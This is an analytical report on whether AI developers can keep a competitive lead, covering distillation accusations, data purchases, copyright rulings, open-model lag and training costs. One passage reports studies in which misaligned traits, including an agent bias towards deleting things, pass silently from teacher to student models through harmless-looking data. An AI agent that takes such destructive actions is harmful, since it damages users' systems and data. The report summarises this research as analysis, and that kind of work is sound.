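### Terms of service, hidden reasoning and accusations

To stop rivals from copying their models, developers have long banned customers by contract from using outputs to build competing models, although Lambert notes that nobody had enforced this against smaller developers. They also hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI didn't show users o1's full reasoning, and Google showed Gemini's at first but soon stopped. *The Distillation Game* suggests that hiding the reasoning works only partly, since its student model learned less from summaries than from full traces but still learned something.

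The dispute became public and then diplomatic in 2026. In February OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reported. On February 23 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched particular employees.

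Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set has 20 billion. At $15 per million tokens, that much text would cost $2 million to $6 million, about the price of a few thousand graded tasks. He thinks DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much.

The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much bigger. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months. It also says that distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these in its own research, but it does not give the size of the gains. On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In July, just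 after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether distillation had taken place (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

Moonshot has denied that K3 is a copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters in July that the improvement came from original changes to the model's design. Li's article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release, conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance. Researchers quoted by the South China Morning Post complained that the American government had offered no evidence for its claims about K3 (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

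In July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations against the companies baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese developers in an advisory on September 8. The ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique used around the world, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

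These answers address whether distillation is normal more than whether the companies broke their suppliers' terms. For that reason, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the leading American developers set up, distinguishes authorised from unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's account is detailed, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have not rebutted it point by point, but outsiders can't inspect the records, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls that would hold back its competitors. The disclosures also don't measure how much of China's progress depends on the copying, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* observes.

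Restricting access might slow followers somewhat. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to learn cybersecurity skills from Fable because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's model. A leader that restricts access alone therefore shifts the copying to other models. Lambert thinks fully preventing copying is close to impossible while companies sell access to their best models, and he doesn't expect any leading lab to stop selling it.

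Followers can also legally train on the outputs of open models. Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but started its supervised fine-tuning with data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Even if the American labs stopped all copying through their models' outputs, they would protect only what followers couldn't get from the best open models.

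### What a student inherits, and what it can't get

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up faults that nobody sees in the data. In 2025, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and elsewhere had a model that liked owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could also pass through harmless-looking data in this way, but only when both models started from the same base model.

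*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested for the effect in AI agents, using teachers with a bias towards deletion. Students with 8 billion parameters, taught by a model of the same size, chose deletion in 35.5% of cases, against a baseline of 1.2%. At 32 billion parameters the rate was 22.8%, against 6.6%. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter students ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. The bias also passed between models of different sizes, raising the rate by 13 to 15 percentage points. A follower that filters out visibly bad answers may still copy the teacher's habits, and would have to test its finished model for them.

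The other common warning, that a copy can't beat the original, is disputed. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disagrees, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Lambert gives an older example from Anthropic, whose mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, partly, he thinks, because of good distillation. These examples are consistent with the ceilings in *Solving Without Stopping*, because a developer can combine several teachers and then keep training against checkers, which reward a correct answer even if no teacher could have found it.

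Followers can't use that method to surpass the model they copy where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Programs can check code and maths, but a negotiation strategy or a treatment plan may take months to prove right or wrong, and a judge model will tend to miss the same errors as the models it grades. In those fields, followers can reach roughly the level of the models they copy. To go further, they have to find people who know more than those models, or records of how things turned out.

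## Data that rivals cannot buy

Hospitals have records of which treatments worked, and wholesalers have records of which orders arrived late, but they rarely publish them. If AI developers need records like these and each obtains different ones, data could protect a leader's advantage better than photo tags or tasks from a vendor that also supplies its rivals. Will Depue makes the fullest current case that this will happen, in the post where he forecasts data spending of more than $100 billion a year by 2030.

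### Depue's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Models improve when developers train them on much more data, and public text is running out.
2. Every developer buys the same chips, so compute sets none of them apart.
3. New data will therefore come from private collections and from people paid to create it.
4. Each developer will end up with different data, so their models will diverge and the data will protect them.

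Depue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. Inkling trained on 45 trillion tokens, some of them images, audio and video, so after three more doublings a developer would need more tokens than that. Better methods can postpone this. Moonshot says one algorithm halves the text it needs, which would allow one more doubling.

Depue's better reply is that no gain in efficiency can extract what nobody wrote down. Much of what people know about their jobs exists only in their heads or their employers' files, and models do worst on subjects the web covers thinly. Depue thinks models would already be as good at accounting or legal advice as at programming if they had comparable training data. A commenter on the post suggests simulating physical and biological systems to produce new data, but concedes that nobody can simulate a cell well without understanding it first.

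The second premise holds only among firms that can raise money, and even among those firms, one that reserved its chips early pays less than one that buys late.

The third has more evidence. Labs already license archives, scan books and pay experts to write tasks. Depue expects them to go further by using their high valuations to buy whole companies for their data, running businesses at a loss to collect it, and persuading firms to stop deleting records that a lab might want later.

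The fourth step is the weakest. Depue says that leading models have been similar because they trained on nearly the same internet, and that they have begun to diverge, with OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity. But Depue credits those leads to dedicated research teams as well as data, so we can't tell from these examples which mattered more. Much of the new data comes from vendors that serve several labs. Depue expects those vendors to become strong businesses with their own networks of experts. If they do, they would hold some of the advantage.

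### The last 1% of a job

Data gets more expensive as developers move into obscure subjects, so Depue's case also requires later datasets to be worth more. He argues that a dataset that improves a system by 1% can justify an enormous price if it takes the system from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. He calls this O-ring logic, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

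Suppose an insurer spends $600,000 a year on ten people who process claims. Software that handles 99% of the claims and reliably flags the rest saves $594,000, so automating the last 1% is worth only $6,000. But if the software doesn't flag its errors, somebody has to check every claim. If checking takes half as long as processing, the software saves only $294,000 at 99%. Perfect software would need no checking and would save the full $600,000, so the last 1% would be worth $306,000, more than the first 99%.

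So Depue's claim is right for jobs in which mistakes are hard to spot. But where software can recognise which cases to pass to a person, the last 1% is worth about as much as any other 1%. A lab might therefore gain more from examples that teach a model when to ask for help than from examples of every rare case.

### Paying for exclusivity

The simplest way to keep data from rivals is to pay the vendor not to sell it to them. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A vendor that expected to sell the same tasks to four or five labs would ask for roughly that much.

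At $1,000 each, 1,000 tasks would cost $1 million without exclusivity and $4 million to $5 million with it. A rival that wants similar tasks can commission them from another vendor for about $1 million. The extra $3 million to $4 million therefore delays the rival only for as long as it takes to work out what to order and get it made. That delay may cover a good part of the tasks' useful life, since they stop being useful once models can pass them. The premium could be worth paying for a lab trying to reach a new market first, but the lab would have to pay it again for the next batch.

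Labs also work with software firms, which know the unusual cases in their own products better than any contractor does. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's work with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. The terms are private, but Barber and Denain think the software firms are probably helping to create environments or tasks. A software firm can also refuse access to every lab. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

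Publishers' archives were among the first collections that AI developers licensed. *platforms are selling your work to ai vendors with impunity*, a blog post from the early days of these deals, mentions Axel Springer and the Associated Press and says that OpenAI's offers to news companies usually did not exceed $5 million each. Any well-funded lab can afford that, and the publisher can sell the archive again unless the licence is exclusive. Such deals therefore mostly give a developer permission to use the text and a convenient way to get it.

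### Ooak

The newest data trade is in companies' internal records. Ooak, a Paris start-up, licenses emails, chats and project files from companies and turns them into training environments for American labs. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) traces the business to a failed attempt by Ooak's chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, to interest OpenAI in an AI tutor. OpenAI wanted the tutor's maths problems instead, because they came with answers that researchers could check a model against.

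Company records can contain answers too. A purchase order records a decision, and the warehouse's records show whether the goods arrived, so a lab can give a model the same decision and compare its choice with what happened. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that records of outcomes like these will keep their value longest.

Ooak's suppliers typically have 50 to 500 employees, and it pays them $50,000 to $1 million a deal, or more for rare data. About 70 organisations have signed up, including law firms, finance firms and research labs. The process works like this:

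1. The supplier chooses which records Ooak may read, and Ooak's software retrieves them from the tools that employees use.
2. The software replaces each person's name with the same substitute everywhere, so that a reader can still follow a decision from an email to a project ticket.
3. Ooak's staff look for identifying details that the software missed.
4. The supplier inspects a sample and must approve the release before a lab sees anything.

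Ooak says its revenue run rate has passed $100 million, a figure based on its average over two months, so it represents about $17 million of actual sales. The company had three people in June and has about 30 now. Even if Ooak had paid all 70 suppliers the usual maximum of $1 million, the total would have been $70 million. It says it makes a profit on every deal. The value it adds apparently comes from finding, cleaning and connecting the records.

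Licensing records through a broker such as Ooak gives a lab little lasting protection. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) reports that suppliers keep their intellectual property, so they can license the same records elsewhere unless a contract forbids it. Ooak wants 200 suppliers by June 2027, and a rival broker could sign up 200 others. Ooak's staff can't be sure what labs need, because asking for a particular kind of record would reveal where a lab's model is weak. So before recommending a set of records, Ooak trains small models on it to see whether their scores improve.

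Vouteau says that leading models have converged in performance and that data will decide which labs pull ahead. Depue thinks the models have already started to diverge. Both predict the same future, though, and expect the data business to do well. Shao reports talk of a bubble among data brokers, because a model that can apply what it learned from one task to related work would need fewer examples.

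### Records of failed companies

Buying a company's records should give more control than licensing them. In August 2026 Google won the bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal data with a bid of $10 million. The airline had stopped flying in May. Google outbid Mercor, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news site's summary of the magazine's report.

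Early reports described 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that a court filing in November raised the totals to about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams messages. At those totals, Google paid less than half a cent a message. One graded task costs at least $200, but Google will have to do a lot of work on the messages before it can train a model on them.

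The connections between records are worth more than individual messages. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A support ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and GitHub stores the code change. Together, these records show an AI agent how people solved the problem.

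The links between records make the Spirit data useful, so the contract requires whoever removes identities to preserve them. Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*, found that Google also chooses, or at least approves, the firm that removes the identities, and pays for that work on top of the $10 million. The links also make it easier to work out who somebody is. In October, 121 members of Congress asked the companies to halt the deal, warning that removing names doesn't necessarily make data anonymous, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*.

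The flight attendants' union dropped its objection after Google agreed to exclude medical, drug-testing, safety and disciplinary records. Google also accepted an independent assessor chosen jointly with the union. A judge approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). Privacy concerns therefore made the purchase more expensive and reduced the data Google received. A small developer would have found three months of legal fees and negotiations harder to afford than the data itself.

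Most sales are much smaller. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto start-up this year, received about $25,000 for its code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its workspace data. The broker, SimpleClosure, has handled more than 150 deals since April. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX has also discussed buying start-ups' data to train its Grok models. It also notes that in Europe a defunct company can't sell records it never had the right to sell.

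Nobody knows how much this data improves a model. No company has released tests comparing real company records with the alternatives, according to the summary of MIT Technology Review's report. The same summary says the manager who leads this work at Surge thinks varied, detailed Slack conversations from one firm are sometimes more valuable than another firm's chats, emails and calendars combined. A buyer may not learn how valuable a firm's records are until it has paid for them.

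### Copyright as a barrier

A developer can also lose access to data because the law forbids copying it. The American case most relevant to labels concerns Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Court decisions are public, but Westlaw's editors label them with headnotes, short summaries of each point of law.

The start-up ROSS Intelligence bought training data for a rival search tool from a contractor whose lawyers had written questions and answers using the headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed the next year, saying the lawsuit had stopped it from raising money. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. It was the first American appeals ruling on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's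 *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The court also distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether chatbot developers may train on copyrighted text.

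In June 2025, two California judges ruled for Anthropic and Meta on that question, although the judge in Meta's case said such copying will often be illegal. The judge in Anthropic's case allowed the company to train on books and scan printed copies it had bought, but not to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

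Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 a book for roughly half a million books. If the ruling on scanning holds, a newcomer could buy printed copies of the same books and legally scan them. At an assumed $20 each, the copies would cost $10 million before scanning, less than 1% of what Anthropic paid.

But Anthropic could afford the settlement, which equalled about two weeks of its compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, whereas ROSS closed years before any court had ruled against it. Developers that collected data early may still gain where the owner has since started charging for it, as social media platforms have done by selling their users' posts to AI developers. Legal costs seem to favour firms that can pay over firms that started early, and to favour the owners of protected work most of all. Thomson Reuters didn't need to build a leading AI model to keep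 ROSS out.

### Owners who refuse, and owners who sell twice

Depue's argument assumes that labs will obtain the best private data. In June 2026 HubSpot agreed to buy Warmly, a start-up that makes AI agents. Eight days later, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's Slack messages, code history and meeting transcripts. Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald, turned down that offer and several others. Miskell, whose company was closing, had less reason to refuse. Labs may therefore find it easiest to buy the records that their owners value least, though Ooak's suppliers include law and finance firms that are still operating.

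Another reader of Depue's post expects most large companies to insist on contracts that bar AI suppliers from keeping any data they receive, and to change suppliers if they suspect cheating. The reader adds that many publishers now regret the licences they sold to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, because the data has become more valuable. If so, those licences will cost more to renew, which would help the richest labs, but the publishers will take a larger share of the gain.

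Owners who do sell their data usually have no reason to sell it only once. When Google offered in June 2026 to pay developers of popular Android apps for their code, it told them the deal was non-exclusive and they would keep all their rights. A non-exclusive deal was probably cheaper for Google, but it left the developers free to sell the same code to OpenAI.

A lab that secures exclusive data still has to sell access to the model trained on it. Rivals can then train their own models on its answers, which works best where the answers show the whole method. An agent that privately handles a company's invoices gives rivals much less to train on than a public chatbot does.

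The same reader's most consequential objection is that models could keep learning after release, inside each customer's own systems, with nothing going back to the lab. An insurer's model would learn the rare cases from the insurer's claims, and no rival lab or insurer would see those claims. The data would then tie the insurer to its supplier, but labs would compete for new customers on how quickly their models learn. Depue answers that such breakthroughs are unpredictable, while collecting data works now. That is a reasonable basis for a lab's budget, but an investor who expects data to protect a lab for ten years is betting that no such breakthrough will happen.

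### Applying the four tests

Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026), which opposes early regulation of AI markets, argues that data alone seldom gives a firm durable power, because the data would have to be unique, hard to replicate and necessary to rivals. The four tests from earlier in the report produce a more mixed result:

| Exclusive data | Scarce? | Can the holder exclude others? | Costly to reproduce? | Keeps its value? |
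|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded tasks under an exclusive contract | No, other vendors make similar ones | Yes, for those tasks | About the ordinary price | Until models pass them |
| A publisher's archive | Partly, since other publishers cover the same events | Only with an exclusive licence | Impossible to recreate, but substitutes exist | Yes for history, no for news |
| A software firm's help | Yes | Depends on the contract | Up to about $300,000 to copy a complex product, more to learn its odd cases | Until the product changes |
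| A failed company's records | No, companies fail constantly | Yes, if the buyer gets sole rights | Cheap to replace with another company's | Fades, since nothing new arrives |
| A working company's licensed records | Sometimes | Rarely | Moderate | Yes, if the licence continues |
| Users' own activity | Yes, for a dominant product | Yes, unless a court orders sharing | Requires a similar number of users | Yes, constantly renewed |

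Of these, only users' activity passes all four tests, and the search experiment suggested that even this may not decide who wins customers. A long exclusive licence to a working company's outcome records could come close to passing, especially in fields such as medicine where few organisations hold such records. The owner would price the licence accordingly and could raise the price at every renewal.

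The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published Casado and Lauten's case against data moats in 2019, now recommends that start-ups seek exclusive data. Its *fruits of the walled garden* compares AI labs to farms that used to supply restaurants and have started opening their own. It advises start-ups to find data that no one else can get, in fields where access to information is restricted. On this view, exclusive data protects the firms that hold it from the labs, rather than one lab from another.

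Thomson Reuters has such data, a collection that its editors extend whenever courts issue new decisions. But copyright covers the editors' wording, not the law it describes. A rival that does not use the headnotes can now have a model read the public decisions and write its own summaries, for a tiny fraction of what the editors cost.

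## Whether a lead in model training lasts

A rival that uses a model to summarise court decisions still needs a good model, which someone has to train. If labelled data rarely protects a developer for long, training might do so instead. It can leave a company with four things its rivals lack: a finished model, the chips to train the next one, methods that outsiders don't know, and staff who know what to try.

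### How long a finished model stays ahead

A developer can keep a model's parameters private indefinitely, but that doesn't help much if other firms can train a model that does the same work. Epoch AI measured how long this takes by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which customers can use but not download. Between January and May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average.

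The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. Epoch AI then took three steps:

1. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it picked the highest-scoring open model available.
2. It looked back for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model.
3. It counted the days in between and averaged them over the whole period.

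The second step favours open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright lengthened the average lag to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

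The average gap was 8 points. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Comparisons listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also found lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in reasoning about furniture assembly. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, and closed labs don't always release their best models. Four months is therefore the low end, and I would guess seven is closer for difficult work.

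A seven-month lead is still short, and it belongs to closed developers as a group. The company in first place may have no lead over its nearest competitor. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

Followers also need much less compute to reach a given score. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 in January 2026. Training GPT-5 took about 11 times as many operations, and it scored only slightly higher. Training Grok 4 took about 86 times as many, and it scored 147.4. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for the two American models speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to remove the difference. Patel attributes how quickly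 followers catch up to the data they extract from leading models, though published methods help too.

### What happens to the price

While rivals catch up, the price that customers will pay for a given level of ability falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of hard science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

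The cost of a given level of performance drops 66% a quarter when that level is new and 32% a quarter two years later. At the early rate, work that costs $100 when a capability first appears costs about $24 four months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it.

Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites other work that found falls of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and level of performance. A reader of Roodman and Bye's post points out that AI companies have sold at a loss, so investors may have paid for part of the fall. Another argues that the price of finished work has fallen more slowly, because businesses also pay for retries and for people to check the results.

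The best models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip match the leading models of at most a year earlier. Epoch AI therefore thinks a company can hardly keep a market advantage unless it keeps improving its models or offers something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

The economist Alex Tabarrok is more optimistic about the leaders. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear, because new frontier models also cost less to run at any given level of capability. That is a good argument for the value of a developer's next model, but not of its last one. Open models have also become a greater threat. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks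 behind Anthropic's revenue.

A cheap model can still be a bad buy if it often fails. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, multiplies the price of an attempt by the average number of attempts a model needs to succeed. It concludes that a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries is no cheaper, but by its formula that model costs three-quarters as much (0.25 × 3). The conclusion holds only if failed attempts cost extra, as they do when a person has to spot them. The note adds that a model that misreads a task once will tend to misread it again, so the formula underestimates the cost of weak models.

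### Recovering a billion dollars

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, about what Cottier and colleagues' trend implies for a leading run at the start of 2027, and its developer profits from it only until rivals catch up. To break even with a four-month lead, the developer has to earn $250 million a month from the model, after the cost of running it for customers.

The compute margin is the share of revenue left after that running cost. OpenAI's rose from 35% in January 2024 to 70% in October 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?* The developer needs $357 million of revenue a month at a 70% margin and $714 million at 35%.

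| Length of the lead | Margin needed each month | Revenue needed each month, at a 70% margin | Margin needed in the first month, if it then shrinks 30% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $500 million | $714 million | $588 million |
| 4 months | $250 million | $357 million | $395 million |
| 7 months | $143 million | $204 million | $327 million |
| 12 months | $83 million | $119 million | $304 million |

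The last column allows for prices falling 66% a quarter, or about 30% a month. If margins shrink that fast, a longer lead hardly helps. Even a lead that never ended would bring in only 3.3 times the first month's margin, so that margin has to be at least $300 million. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because lower prices attract more customers and the developer's own running costs fall too.

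The number of customers matters more than the length of the lead. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.6 billion a month, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's share-sale filing. If Anthropic kept 70% of that after running costs, it could pay for a $1 billion training run in about eight days. A start-up with an equally good model, the same margin and $100 million of monthly revenue would need more than 14 months, and by then its model would be obsolete.

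The final training run is also only part of the cost. In 2024 it made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute. At that share, a company that spends $1 billion on a final run spends about $10.4 billion on research compute in total. Recovering that in four months takes $2.6 billion a month. Only a handful of companies have enough sales to do this, and they have to do it again for the next model.

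A developer can keep its revenue after losing its lead, for reasons that have little to do with training. If its model comes built into an office program or a phone, it reaches people who never compare models. Companies also get used to a supplier, trust it with their data and write software around its products. In early 2026 large companies kept choosing premium frontier models, according to the data firm YipitData. Users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, switched freely, and by the end of March they were paying about 15% less per token than in January. Falling behind can still slow a developer's growth, even if it keeps many customers. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% in the third quarter after growing about 144% in the second, according to Fortune's November 2026 report on its accounts, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period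 when its models compared badly with OpenAI's.

### "We have no moat"

People have argued about this since May 2023, when a memo by a senior Google engineer leaked under the title "We have no moat". It argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a significant barrier against competitors, and that Google should aim to own the open-source ecosystem. At the time, many researchers were adapting Meta's LLaMA model, and Stanford had released one adaptation, Alpaca, two months earlier.

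The memo was right that open models would follow closely. They have trailed by months ever since, with an average lag of only about three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The memo was wrong, or at least premature, about which companies would stay in the lead. That September, Vipra and Korinek (2023) replied in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the barriers to making the very best models were considerable, and discussed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main commercial players. Three years later, the same three companies top Epoch AI's index. Google reached the top by selling access to closed models, and Chinese developers now make the strongest open ones.

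### Fixed costs, chips and capital

Vipra and Korinek base their argument on the fixed cost of training, which is the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A $1 billion run costs $20 per customer when spread over 50 million customers and $2,000 when spread over 500,000. Inputs that money can't quickly expand, such as chips, data and experienced researchers, also push the market towards fewer firms. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

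Both halves of that forecast look right so far, though the frontier has three leaders instead of one. There may be three partly because running a model costs more than they assumed. They described the cost of serving customers as very low, but at a 70% compute margin, 30 cents of every dollar of revenue goes on running the model. A firm with twice as many customers spends less on training per customer, but saves very little per customer on running the model.

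Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 20 years of spending at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Fortune's November report puts all of Anthropic's future commitments at about $895 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure.

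Those contracts keep chips away from competitors, which matters while demand for tokens grows faster than the supply. But a company has to keep buying to hold its lead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so a company that stopped buying would lose more than 60% of its share in that time. The contracts also commit companies to future payments. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, a sixth of what Mowshowitz says it has committed to spend on compute, and the rest has to come from future customers and investors.

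Anthropic's history suggests that this advantage is in money rather than training. Investors valued the company at only $15 billion in December 2023. It has since raised $141 billion, used the money to reach the front and matched much richer companies. In August, Epoch AI used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute at the frontier.

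Money alone doesn't produce a leading model, though. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world, but SpaceX made neither of the models that shared first place in October. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored 130.6 on the index, while OpenAI's o3, from the same month, scored 147.3. Meta did not lack chips. *The Salience of Data*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, says it would be silly to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to have more compute than Meta or Alphabet in the next three or four years. Meta then spent heavily on hiring people, including Scale's founder. A year later its Muse Spark scored 155.1, within three points of the best model on the market. It seems that a rich company without the skill to train a leading model can acquire most of it in about a year.

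A large advantage in compute gives only a short lead, as the example of China's developers shows. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, yet Chinese models are only months behind, according to Epoch AI's measurements.

### Methods and people

Unpublished methods are harder to assess from outside. OpenAI's reasoning models are the best test so far, because OpenAI did not explain how it trained them. Rivals evidently worked out the general idea much faster than they learned to carry it out well. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1-preview. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis of a test in which models solve unusual machine learning problems, found that no open model had matched o1 on those problems 11 months on.

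James Betker, then a research engineer at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that methods matter less than people think, because nearly all of the many models he had trained ended up at the same point if they trained on the same dataset for long enough. If he is right, the dataset determines the result, and a better method reaches it with less compute. A secret method can therefore save a developer a lot of money on chips, but a richer rival with the same data can match the result by spending more.

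Researchers who change jobs also take their knowledge of training methods with them. MBI Deep Dives doubts that talent can protect any lab because researchers change jobs easily. It is also suspicious of investors who cite a company's "culture" when they can't name another advantage. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, one of the leading labs in Vipra and Korinek's survey, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier.

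| What training leaves behind | Scarce? | Can the owner exclude others? | Costly to reproduce? | Keeps its value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished model | For about four to seven months | The parameters, yes, but anyone can buy its answers | Much cheaper for a follower | No, the price of its abilities falls fastest at first |
| Reserved compute | Yes, while chips are short | Yes, by contract | Yes, in money and years | Only if the owner keeps buying |
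| Unpublished methods | At first | Until staff leave or others work them out | Hard to discover, easier to repeat | Until a better method appears |
| Skilled staff | Yes | No, they can resign | A rich firm needs about a year | While they stay and keep up |

None of the four passes every test. Compute comes closest, and what keeps it going is a steady supply of money.

### When AI does the research

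This could change if a good model helps its owner build the next one faster. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this use of AI "AI R&D automation", or "recursive self-improvement" when it needs no human intervention. AISI's *Technical primer* describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. The company in front would then pull further ahead.

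According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October filing, "closing the loop" is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Companies list risks at length in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this isn't quite a forecast. It does suggest that Anthropic doesn't expect its current models to protect it from competitors.

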